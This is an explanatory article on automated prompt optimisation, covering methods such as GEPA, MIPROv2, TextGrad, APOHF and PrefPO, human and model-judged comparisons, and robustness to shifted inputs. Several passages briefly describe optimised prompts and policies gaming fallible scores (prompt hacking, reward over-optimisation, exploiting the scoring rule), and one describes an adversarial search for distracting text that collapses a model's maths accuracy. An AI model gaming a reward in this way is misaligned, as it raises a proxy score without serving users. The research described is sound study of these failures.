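# Automated prompt optimisation from preferences and contrasts, and how well its prompts hold up on varied inputs

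## What a prompt optimiser does and what it has to withstand

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for better instructions to a language model. A prompt is the instruction, often with a few worked examples, that a model receives along with each input. Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the quality of the answers, and people long improved their prompts by trial and error. A prompt optimiser automates this work by generating new versions of a prompt, measuring how well each one does and keeping the better ones. The model that carries out the task does not change. The approach suits developers who cannot retrain a model because its owner keeps the weights (the billions of numbers set during training) private and sells access through an interface, or because they have too little data or money.

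Prompt optimisation usually uses two language models, though one model can fill both roles. The task model carries out the task with the prompt. The optimiser model reads the results and writes new prompts. The search starts from a seed prompt, typically a sentence or two written by a person, and the program uses a score to identify which prompts work better. The score may come from comparing the output with a known answer, from running code, or from a judge, a language model that grades outputs or picks the better of two.

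### The objective and the loop

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, write down the usual objective. The optimiser looks for the prompt p that maximises

E[r(LLM(p, x), y)], with (x, y) ~ P.

In this formula, x is an input, y is the right answer to it, LLM(p, x) is the task model's output for prompt p and input x, and r is the score, for instance 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over all the examples that the distribution P could supply. Nobody can compute that average, so the optimiser uses the mean score on the examples it has. The score r is also only an approximate measure of how well the output serves the user, so a prompt can raise it without serving the user better, a failure known as prompt hacking.

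Suppose a shop wants to extract the order number and delivery date from customers' e-mails as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The seed prompt is "Extract the order number and delivery date as JSON." An output scores 1 if it parses and both fields are right. The optimiser runs the task model with the seed prompt on ten e-mails, and six outputs are right. Of the four failures, two wrap the JSON in a friendly sentence, one gives the date as "14 March" where the answer key has 2026-03-14, and one gives an invoice number instead of the order number. The optimiser model sees the prompt, the outputs and the right answers, and proposes a longer instruction that says to return only the JSON object, write dates as year-month-day and ignore invoice numbers. With this prompt, the task model gets nine of the same ten e-mails right, so the optimiser keeps it. Another proposal adds a rule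 about missing dates and scores eight, so the optimiser discards it. It keeps trying other changes until the budget runs out.

Nearly every method in the field proposes prompts, runs them, scores them and keeps some, then repeats the loop. The methods differ in what they show the optimiser model before it writes and in which prompts they keep.

Ten e-mails give only a rough measure of a prompt's accuracy, so the optimiser can choose a prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose twenty prompts would each get 70% of e-mails right in the long run. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would score nine or ten out of ten would be about 96%. The optimiser would keep that prompt and show a gain that does not exist. Careful experiments therefore split the data three ways. The optimiser learns from the training examples and chooses among prompts by their scores on a validation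 set, and the experimenters report the result on a held-out test set used in neither step.

### What prompt methods take from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model for tasks where people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early source, describes a system that learned from a human overseer, who compared short stretches of its behaviour and said which was better. The system got no reward from its environment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models.

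They began by training GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers had written. Then the labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs, one output better and one worse. From these pairs a separate network, the reward model, learned to give any output a number R. Its loss on one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

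where y⁺ is the output the labeller preferred, y⁻ the other one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between the two rewards thus acts as the log-odds that a labeller prefers y⁺, which is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. With a gap of 2 the implied probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the reward model has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts its weights accordingly.

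In the last step the language model itself learns. Reinforcement learning calls it the policy, because it chooses what to do. It answers requests, collects rewards and adjusts its weights so as to maximise the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The second term is the penalty for drift. It compares the probability π of an answer under the current policy with its probability π₀ under the model as it stood before this step, and β sets how much a difference costs. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it used to be costs 2.3β. (InstructGPT's full objective also has a term for ordinary web text, which limits losses on public benchmarks.)

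The penalty is needed because the reward model is fallible. Ouyang's team tested reward models on labellers whose choices they had not been trained on, and the models predicted the preferred output 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A policy trained to maximise such a reward without a penalty ends up producing text that the reward model overrates. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and counts over-optimisation among the method's persistent risks.

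Prompt methods keep only parts of this scheme. Some keep the pairwise comparison. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a language model replaces the labeller and compares two outputs directly, so there is no reward model to train. Others keep only the idea of a reward, one number per output. Nearly all drop the last step, which changes the task model's weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines prompt optimisation as raising a model's reward by updating "its instructions rather than its weights". Methods that do use reinforcement learning to train a prompt-writing model change only that model's weights, not the task model's.

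Because the task model's weights are frozen, the optimiser changes only the prompt, and a person can read those changes, delete a line or go back to an earlier version. But the prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has and information that fits in the text. Prompt optimisation also usually drops the drift penalty. Nothing in the objective above favours a prompt that stays near its seed, so prompts can grow long and odd as long as the score goes up.

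### Contrastive learning and its looser namesake

The other family of methods takes its name from contrastive learning, which in its original sense is a way of training a network to represent things as points in space. The loss pulls the points for similar items together and pushes the others apart. One common form uses an anchor item a, a similar item s and a different item d:

max(0, dist(a, s) − dist(a, d) + m).

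Suppose the anchor is a sentence, s is a paraphrase of it at distance 0.4, d is an unrelated sentence at distance 0.5, and the margin m is 0.3. The paraphrase is only 0.1 nearer than the unrelated sentence, so the loss is 0.2. Training adjusts the weights until that gap is at least 0.3, at which point the loss is zero and this triple no longer changes the weights.

The term "contrastive" has since taken on a broader meaning. Lambert calls a loss contrastive if it comes from comparing two or more examples and cannot be computed on each one separately. The reward-model loss above meets that definition, even though it does not place examples in an embedding space.

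Most prompt methods called "contrastive" do not use a contrastive loss. They show a language model a prompt that scored well and one that scored badly, or a solved e-mail and a failed one, and ask it what makes the difference. The answer goes into the next prompt. This needs little compute and no access to weights, but it lacks the guarantee that the gradient of a contrastive loss gives a direction that reduces the loss. The language model's explanation of why one prompt beat another may be wrong, and the only way to check it is to run the resulting prompt and look at the score.

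### GEPA, MIPROv2, TextGrad and their forerunners

An early optimiser of this kind is APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), introduced by Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. In APE, a model guesses candidate instructions from a few input-output pairs, and each candidate is run and scored so that the best can be kept. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which adds a memory of earlier prompts that the optimiser model sees, sorted by score, when it writes new ones. Newer methods are usually compared with three later optimisers.

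*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) imitates the way neural networks are trained, but uses written criticism instead of numbers. Ordinary training works backwards from an error at the output, computing gradients that show how each weight should change. In TextGrad, a language model first explains how an answer should improve, then uses that explanation and the original exchange to explain how the prompt should improve. Another call rewrites the prompt accordingly. The term "gradient" is a metaphor here, since no calculus is involved. In the prompt experiments, GPT-3.5 was the task model and GPT-4o the critic. Each of twelve rounds used three training questions, and a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on the validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on a test of counting objects, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

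MIPROv2 chooses instructions and demonstrations (worked examples) together. Its usual reference, *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), calls the method MIPRO. The optimiser first runs the task on training inputs and saves the runs that score well as demonstrations. Next, a language model drafts instructions from a summary of the data, an outline of the program and some of those demonstrations. A statistical model then learns which combinations of instruction and demonstrations tend to score well, and guides the search towards promising ones. Each trial tests a combination on a small random batch. Periodically, the optimiser runs the leading combination on the full training set, and it finally selects the one that scores best there. The weak point is that the drafts are fixed once the search begins, so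 a failure in one trial cannot lead to a better-worded instruction in the next. With Llama-3-8B as the task model, MIPRO beat the simpler optimisers on five of seven tasks.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), goes back to rewriting the prompt after every trial. The optimiser model reads full traces of a few runs, including the reasoning, any tool calls, the score, and written feedback such as a compiler's error message. It then identifies what went wrong and revises the instruction. If the revision does better on the same few examples, it joins a pool of candidates and is run on the validation set. To choose which candidate to revise next, GEPA records which prompts did best on each validation example. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every example, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples. A prompt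 with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a few examples that no other prompt solves. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule improved on the seed prompts by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the current best prompt.

How these optimisers rank depends on who runs the comparison, and each team's own method tends to come out on top. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average score of 53.0 for the unoptimised prompts, 58.7 for MIPROv2, 59.1 for TextGrad and 65.2 for their own GEPA, which beat the other two optimisers on every benchmark. Singhal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on nine reasoning tasks and found their own PrefPO ahead on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two.

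The MIPRO and GEPA experiments also support different conclusions about what to optimise. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues got more from good demonstrations than from good instructions on almost every task, except for tasks governed by conditional rules. A year later GEPA, which changes only instructions, beat MIPROv2, which changes both. Agrawal's team attributes this partly to newer models following instructions better. That is plausible, but the two optimisers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. All the task models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

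GEPA has also been compared directly with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 over the six benchmarks, against 48.9 for GRPO. It needed between about 1,800 and 7,100 trial runs per benchmark, while GRPO had 24,000. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of competition maths problems, by 38.0 to 32.0. So a method can leave the weights unchanged without getting weaker results overall, at least with a small model and a limited budget.

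### What can change once the search is over

The objective applies to one distribution P, one task model and one exact wording, but all three change when a prompt is in daily use.

The mildest case is a fresh example of the same kind, such as tomorrow's e-mails from the same customers about the same sorts of order. Even this can change which prompt scores best. In one of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' tasks, the model sorts iris flowers into species from their measurements. MIPRO reached 98.4% on the training flowers and 88.6% on the test flowers, while a plain random search over demonstrations reached 95.2% and 94.1%. Choosing by training score would have picked the prompt that did worse on the test flowers. The classic Iris collection has only 150 flowers, so a gap like this comes down to a few flowers.

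The population may also change. For example, the shop may start to serve business customers, whose e-mails list twelve orders at once. Li and colleagues call the data used in the search the source group and the new data the target group. They ran APE with GPT-3.5 to find prompts for classifying the sentiment of reviews from Yelp, where people rate local businesses, and from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The task and labels were the same for both. Accuracy on Yelp reviews was 69.1% with prompts from the Flipkart search, against 79.7% with prompts from the Yelp search.

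Perturbed inputs are a narrower kind of variation. The e-mail is one the prompt could handle, but the customer has typed "ordr nubmer", or a mail program has broken the lines in odd places. This variation is the easiest to test because the right answer does not change, so a developer can damage examples that already have labels and reuse the labels.

The prompt can change as well, for instance when a colleague tidies its wording or pastes it into a template with other instructions. Yang and colleagues report GSM8K scores for two phrases that ask for much the same thing, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, while a longer request to work the problem out step by step, so as to be sure of the answer, scored 58.8%. The iris prompt at first misspelled the species "versicolor" as "versicolour", and removing the extra letter raised the unoptimised program's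 accuracy from 32% to 40.9%. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately looked for a harmful change by running GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that lowered the score while leaving the task description intact. A few lines of trivia, about honey and the Nile among other things, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model had copied out the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

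The task model may be replaced because it has been withdrawn or a cheaper one has appeared. The same experiments gave a more encouraging result here. Prompts that GEPA had developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points gained by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. The gains were uneven, at 27.7 points on a question-answering benchmark and 1.1 on one of the maths benchmarks.

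Finally, the e-mails may arrive in another language. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on data that was over 96% English and found that it only sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Other conventions may change along with the language. A Spanish customer who writes 3/4/2026 means the third of April, so a date rule developed on American e-mails will produce valid JSON with the wrong date. The developer also has to decide whether to translate the prompt or leave it in English, and a score for one option does not show how well the other will work.

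## Choosing a prompt from human comparisons

Most of the optimisers above need a score for each prompt, which usually comes from examples with known answers. A chatbot user rarely has any. Someone who wants a kinder reply to a complaint cannot supply an answer key, and a judge model's score would rest on a guess about what that person means by kind. The user could mark each reply out of ten, but people do not use such a scale consistently. A reply that earned a 7 may look like a 5 once a better one has appeared. Choosing between two replies requires no scale. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a woman who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. Prompting gets her close, but then she cannot describe what is still wrong. She can still tell which picture is closer to her memory,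 even if she cannot quantify the difference.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people steer a text summariser or a photo editor by giving feedback on its results. People who compared two results at a time needed fewer rounds and spent less time on each item than people who rated one. Mean satisfaction with the summaries was 63.8 out of 100 for those who compared and 57.0 for those who rated, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study gives better evidence of a saving in effort than of a gain in quality. It bears on prompt optimisation only indirectly, because the feedback adjusted settings such as summary length, not the prompt.

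### From choices to a hidden score

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, turned the idea into a search problem. Each prompt x has a latent score u(x), which measures how much the user likes what the prompt produces. The user cannot state it and the program cannot observe it. In each round the program shows the responses from two prompts, and the user picks one. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model connects the choice to the scores:

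P(x₁ ≻ x₂) = σ(u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that the user prefers the response from prompt x₁ to the response from x₂. The function σ is the logistic function, which also appears in the reward-model loss of RLHF. Equal scores therefore give a probability of 0.5, and a larger difference moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Because the model is probabilistic, it allows for careless clicks and for prompts that happen to produce a poor response.

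The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore rank the prompts without showing whether the best one is any good. Ou and colleagues also point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model cannot reproduce such a cycle because it gives each prompt a single score.

### How APOHF chooses the next pair

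With 200 prompts there are 19,900 possible pairs, too many for any user to judge. Choosing which pairs to show is a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler has several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide pulls between learning about the machines and playing the one that seems best. In the dueling version, the gambler pulls two at once and learns only which paid more.

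Lin and colleagues call their algorithm APOHF (Automated Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback). It starts from a few examples of the task or from a draft prompt. In the main experiment, they gave ChatGPT five input-output pairs at a time, drawn at random from a set of 100, and had it write a likely instruction for turning the inputs into the outputs. Repeating this produced a fixed pool of 200 prompts. The language model MPNet converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

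A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, learns to predict the latent score from the embedding. Write h(x; θ) for its prediction, where x now stands for the prompt's embedding and θ for the network's weights. After each answer from the user, the program trains the network afresh on all the comparisons so far by minimising

−Σ [y log σ(h(x₁; θ) − h(x₂; θ)) + (1 − y) log σ(h(x₂; θ) − h(x₁; θ))] + λ‖θ‖².

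The sum runs over past comparisons. In each one, x₁ and x₂ are the two prompts, and y is 1 if the user preferred the response from x₁ and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two logarithms contributes to the sum. This is the reward-model loss again, applied to prompts. The last term is λ, set at 0.1, times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme weights when there are few comparisons.

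The program then picks two prompts. The first is the one with the highest predicted score. The second is the prompt x that maximises an upper confidence bound, meaning a prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty:

h(x; θ) + ν √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d), where d = ∇h(x; θ) − ∇h(x₁; θ).

Here x₁ is the first prompt, already chosen, and ν sets the size of the bonus. The gradient ∇h(x; θ) lists how much the predicted score of x would change if each network weight changed slightly. If two prompts have similar gradients, the difference d is small, and the network can hardly learn anything about one without learning the same about the other. The matrix V = λI + Σ ddᵀ records the pairs shown so far, where I is the identity matrix, ᵀ marks a transpose and the sum is over the gradient differences d of those pairs. V is large in directions that earlier comparisons have covered, so its inverse V⁻¹ is small in those directions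 and they add little to the bonus.

Suppose the first prompt has a predicted score of 2.0. A near-copy has a predicted score of 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unusual prompt has 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.9. With ν = 1, their upper bounds are 1.9 and 2.1, so the program shows the unusual prompt. With ν = 0, the rule as written would select the first prompt again, since no other prompt has a higher prediction. Lin and colleagues found that ν = 0 made results worse, but that raising ν to 10 did little harm because the first prompt is chosen without any bonus.

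The task model runs both prompts, the user picks a response, and the loop starts again. When the budget runs out, the program retrains the network once more and returns the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has shown. Lin and colleagues sketch an argument that, if the latent score is linear in the embedding, the combined shortfall of the two prompts chosen in any round is at most 3ν times the uncertainty of the pair. They offer it as intuition, and it doesn't prove the bound for the neural network.

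### The three experiments

All three experiments ran for 150 comparisons and tested the method against the same three baselines. Random search ignores the feedback. Linear dueling bandits replace the network with a linear function. Double Thompson sampling trains ten networks to represent uncertainty about the scores, then chooses each of the two prompts using a separate random sample from that uncertainty.

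The first experiment covered 30 small tasks, such as naming the larger of two animals, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model. On average over the tasks, APOHF stayed ahead of all three rival methods. The number of comparisons needed varied widely among the individual tasks that Lin and colleagues show. For picking out the second letter of a word, the best instruction's accuracy rose from 0 to 1.00 after four comparisons. For antonyms, it rose from 0.45 to 0.70 after ten, as an instruction to add "un-" was replaced by one that asked for the opposite. For sentiment classification, it was still 0 after 60 comparisons and reached 0.90 by 120.

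Lin and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same 20 validation items they used to simulate the user's choices. There was no held-out test set, so the accuracies don't measure how well the prompts would work on new inputs. The instruction that scored 1.00 on the animal task ended with a stray list of five animals, apparently left over from the examples, and a user who sees only responses would never notice it.

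In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues searched for prompts for DALL-E 3, an image generator. They wrote four detailed scene descriptions and, for each one, treated the image from one prompt as the picture the user had in mind. APOHF came closest to this target in all four scenes. The pool of 200 prompts made the task easier than it would be in practice, because ten of them were rewordings of the full description, included so that something close to the target would exist. The other 190 kept each sentence of the description with a probability of 0.3. The network took the generated images as input instead of the prompts, so the program needed an image from every prompt before it could rank them.

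The third experiment chose among finished responses without changing the prompt. ChatGPT wrote 50 answers to each of ten questions, and APOHF searched for the best one, again outperforming its rivals. On a question about what to do in Atlantic City, the chosen answer's score rose from 82 to 180 within 20 rounds, when a detailed numbered list replaced a paragraph. APOHF took the questions in turn, so by then it had asked about each only twice and must have applied much of what it learned from one question to the next.

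### How reliable was the simulated user?

Lin and colleagues simulated the user's choices in all three experiments instead of asking people. In the first, they used each prompt's validation accuracy as u(x) and drew the choice at random with the probability from the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. In the image experiment, u(x) was the similarity between a prompt's image and the target image, as measured by the vision model CLIP. In the third, it was the output of a reward model, a version of GPT-2 trained on people's judgments of helpfulness. Those scores reflect some human preference indirectly, but no person looked at the answers being scored.

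Taken literally, the formula makes the first simulated user almost useless. If two prompts have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the user prefers the better one only 57.4% of the time, because σ(0.3) = 0.574. Even a perfect prompt would beat one that always fails only 73.1% of the time, because σ(1) = 0.731. At 57.4%, it takes about 120 repeats of the same comparison before the majority of answers favours the better prompt with 95% certainty, which would use most of the budget on one pair.

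Lin and colleagues explain in the appendix that they rescaled the scores to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, so that the feedback would "not be too noisy". This made the simulated user's choices consistent enough for APOHF to learn from. Two prompts one standard deviation apart differ by 10 after rescaling, so the user prefers the better one with a probability of 0.99995. If accuracies in the pool had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 would become 15, and the user would almost certainly choose the better prompt.

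A real user would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose she sees the two responses to a single input, always recognises a right answer, and picks at random when both are right or both are wrong. She then prefers the more accurate prompt with probability one half plus half the difference in accuracy, whether or not the two prompts tend to fail on the same inputs.

| Accuracies of the two prompts | Formula with raw accuracies | Formula after rescaling (standard deviation 0.2) | Ideal user who sees one input |
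|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.574 | above 0.999 | 0.650 |
| 0.65 and 0.60 | 0.512 | 0.924 | 0.525 |

The second row matters more late in a search, when the remaining candidates have similar scores. When two prompts differ on one validation item in twenty, the rescaled user picks the better one 92% of the time. Nobody could do that from one pair of responses. The user's accuracy also affects the comparison with rival methods, because APOHF's lead shrank as Lin and colleagues increased the noise in their third experiment. At the highest noise levels, all the methods did about equally well.

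APOHF no longer came first in a later test with a newer model. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared APOHF's selection rule with double Thompson sampling and the paper's own method, ID-TAP. (Zhongxiang Dai co-wrote both the APOHF and ID-TAP papers.) The task model was DeepSeek-V3.2, and each user had a pool of 400 persona prompts, which describe the style and character the model should adopt. With ten comparisons per request and a language model simulating the user, responses chosen by APOHF's rule beat a plain response 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.3% for double Thompson sampling and 83.6% for ID-TAP.

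Results from Mao and colleagues suggest that including the predicted best prompt matters more than how its challenger is chosen. Lin and colleagues had replaced both prompts with random ones and seen a clear loss. Mao and colleagues kept the predicted best prompt and drew only its challenger at random. On three datasets, where the full method scored between 0.63 and 0.78, this lowered the score by 0.005 to 0.020, whereas collecting the comparisons at random lowered it by 0.12 to 0.17. ID-TAP picks its challenger by a different formula from APOHF's, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, someone building such an optimiser could reasonably start by comparing the current favourite with a random opponent, and add the confidence bound only if it improves the results.

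### Comparisons made by real people

Measured human agreement is far below the simulated user's, including among InstructGPT's labellers. *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo editing, collected 9,253 answers from 157 raters who compared two edits of the same photograph. Excluding ties, a single rater matched the majority of the other raters on 67.3% of pairs, compared with about half by chance. Some of the disagreement is surely due to taste and some to inattention, but agreement rates alone don't show how much of each.

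People agree more when the difference is clear. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a small blind test in which ten volunteers compared outputs from two optimised prompts on 20 examples. On average, 87% of them agreed with a language-model judge's scores. But the test used only examples where the judge had already given the two outputs different scores, so it left out the ties and near-ties that make up much of a real search.

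The other limit is how many questions a user will answer. Rajagopalan and colleagues take about 50 as typical, a third of the number APOHF used. They argue that a choice between two options reveals too little, so they let the user pick one or more images from a larger set. Ou and colleagues likewise recommend having users rank several results at once. In their summarising task, people who ranked a list with ties allowed reported a satisfaction of 73.7, against 63.8 for pairs. The difference was significant in a direct test, but the study's broader statistical models showed no significant differences in satisfaction among the comparison and list interfaces. APOHF as published handles only pairs, which Lin and colleagues name as a limitation.

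A developer with enough users can choose a prompt without asking anyone to compare replies. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) optimised the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, over eight rounds of tests on its users. In each round, different users got different prompts for about 48 hours, and the team kept the prompt with the largest rise in the share of users who came back the next day, provided it passed safety checks. Each round produced thousands of conversations, yet only two of the eight reached the 95% threshold on their own. Multiplying the measured gains gave a rise of 29.4%, but the estimate fell to 13.2% after correcting for the tendency to pick prompts whose results were partly luck. Next-day return is also a much cruder signal than a choice between two replies, because people come back or stay away for many reasons unrelated to the prompt.

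### Inputs the user never saw, and users who disagree

APOHF's pool is complete before the user answers the first question. If the shop from the earlier example builds its pool from e-mails that each mention one order, probably none of the 200 prompts will explain how to handle an e-mail that mentions twelve. Comparisons can only rank the prompts already in the pool, so the shop would have to generate new prompts. *T-POP* (2025) has no pool and instead uses the comparisons to steer the model's choice of words as it writes. This requires access to the generation process, which many commercial models do not offer.

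The results also depend on which inputs the user sees. If 5% of the e-mails contain several orders, and two prompts differ only in whether they handle those e-mails correctly, the two outputs will be equally good in 95% of comparisons and the user will choose at random. Out of 150 comparisons, seven or eight would be informative, or none if the shop's e-mails all dated from before the business customers arrived. Because the latent score u(x) does not depend on the input, even those few answers would only slightly raise the better prompt's overall score. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) makes the score depend on the input as well and lets the program choose which input to show. Such a program could choose the e-mails for which its score estimates are least certain, provided they are in the collection it draws from.

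Disagreement between users is harder to fix with more data. Suppose half the users prefer a terse prompt to a chatty one with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Their pooled answers split evenly, so the network rates the prompts as equally good, as it would if every user were indifferent. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) quantifies what is lost by making one choice for everyone. If z is the probability that a given user prefers the first option and E is the average over users, the best single choice satisfies a share max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of preferences, while choosing separately for each user satisfies E[max(z, 1 − z)]. In the example, these values are 0.5 and 0.9. If every user had z = 0.7, both would be 0.7, and choosing separately would bring no gain.

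*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) compares choosing prompts for everyone with choosing them for each student. It tested a tutoring chatbot with six fixed prompts, such as a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a patient coach. Each of 350 students asked 24 questions and, after each one, chose between answers from two of the prompts. On the benchmark's scale, showing random pairs scores 0 and always showing the student's two favourite answers scores 100. Showing everyone the pair that had done best with an earlier group of students scored between 5 and 22 on three sets of new students. Showing each student the fixed pair that was best for them in hindsight scored between 66 and 76.

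The CODuel algorithm learns from earlier students how preferences tend to vary, uses that as a first guess about each new student, and revises the guess after every choice. Without hindsight, it scored between 44 and 48, compared with 27 to 30 for a version that started from nothing with each student. Developers whose users visit once and briefly therefore have reason to keep the comparisons from past sessions, even though no single prompt suits everyone.

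The students were also simulated, with GPT-6 Luna playing each of them from a written profile. To check its judgements, two of the paper's authors judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The model agreed with one author 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. By that measure the model was as good a stand-in as a second person, but both authors were also guessing what an imaginary student would like. Puech and colleagues did not test whether real students would have been more satisfied or learned more.

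## Replacing the human with a model that compares and criticises

A person may answer about fifty questions before losing patience. A language model can compare as many outputs as the budget allows, and it can also explain each choice, which APOHF never asked its users to do. But its only guide to what makes a good answer is what the developer has told it. In Singhal and colleagues' method, PrefPO, the developer supplies a starting prompt and a description in ordinary language of what the outputs should be like. A judge model then uses that description to assess outputs in place of the user. Supplying correct answers helps the search but isn't required.

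### The PrefPO loop

The search starts from a small pool of prompts. If the developer has only one, a model writes a variant of it. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program draws two prompts at random from the pool.
2. The task model runs both on the same training inputs.
3. The judge receives the two sets of outputs, the criteria and, if there are any, the right answers. It picks the better set and explains what is wrong with the other.
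4. The optimiser model rewrites the losing prompt to address that criticism.
5. The new prompt joins the pool, where the two older ones also remain.

In the shop example, suppose prompt A is the seed and prompt B adds a rule about date formats. The judge reads ten e-mails with both sets of outputs and prefers B's. It criticises A's outputs for wrapping the JSON in friendly sentences and for giving an invoice number in one case. The optimiser adds two rules to A to produce prompt C. B stays in the pool unchanged, so a later comparison between B and C may lead to a prompt with all three rules.

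The judge never sees the prompts, because Singhal and colleagues want the verdict to rest on "what the prompt produces rather than what it claims to do". Otherwise, a prompt that asked for "accurate, carefully checked data" might win on its wording even when its outputs were no better. The optimiser does see the losing prompt. It continues the judge's conversation, so it also has both sets of outputs, any right answers and the judge's comments.

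Rewriting only the loser makes good use of the criticism, which is mostly about the loser's faults. It also limits how far prompts drift, because the program keeps going back to older prompts in the pool. If every comparison were decided at random, the fifteenth rewrite would on average be about three rewrites away from a starting prompt, compared with fifteen if the optimiser always revised its latest prompt. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is one reason PrefPO's prompts stay shorter than TextGrad's and exploit the scoring rule less often, but they did not test the explanation.

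### Accuracy with and without right answers

The main experiment used nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for earlier language models. GPT-4o was the task model, and GPT-5 was both judge and optimiser. Each task had 50 training examples, with the rest split equally between validation and test sets of about 100 examples each for most tasks. The pool began with two prompts, a bare formatting instruction and the same instruction with "Think step by step before answering" at the end. Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO ten times, for fifteen iterations each, and averaged the results.

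PrefPO's mean accuracy was 0.875 when its judge had the right answers and 0.839 when it didn't. MIPROv2 averaged 0.873, GEPA 0.870 and TextGrad 0.850. On individual tasks, the best methods were mostly within one standard deviation of each other, so their ranking means little.

That figure is well above the 0.713 for an unoptimised prompt, but only slightly above the 0.829 that GPT-4o reached with three worked examples supplied with the dataset. Three tasks account for the whole difference between PrefPO with labels and without.

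| Task | PrefPO with labels | PrefPO without labels | Three worked examples, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendation | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.896 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.915 | 0.807 | 0.676 |
| Disambiguation | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0.856 |
| Mean of the other six | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.839 |

"Without labels" seems to apply only to the training examples. Singhal and colleagues describe choosing the final BBH prompt by its accuracy on the validation set, which requires correct answers, and they leave selection without labelled validation data to future work. A developer with no labels at all would have to choose among seventeen prompts some other way, and would probably score below 0.839.

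### When the judge cannot tell which answer is right

In the disambiguation task, the model reads a sentence such as "Bailey will plan to meet the director at his office" and says whose office it is, or that the sentence is ambiguous. The answer key marks this example as ambiguous. GPT-5 gets only 72% of these questions right. Singhal and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 picked the more accurate prompt, counting ties as correct.

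When GPT-5 could see the correct answers, it picked the better prompt 54% of the time with five examples and 90% with fifty. Without the answers, its accuracy fell from 54% with five examples to 45% with fifty. Rewrites based on fifty labelled examples raised accuracy by 10.7 points on average, while those based on fifty unlabelled examples lowered it by 5.4 points. The final score without labels was still higher than the unoptimised score, at 0.677 compared with 0.548. Since the average rewrite without labels lowered accuracy, the gain must have come from the step-by-step starting prompt, from choosing the best of many prompts on the validation set, or from both.

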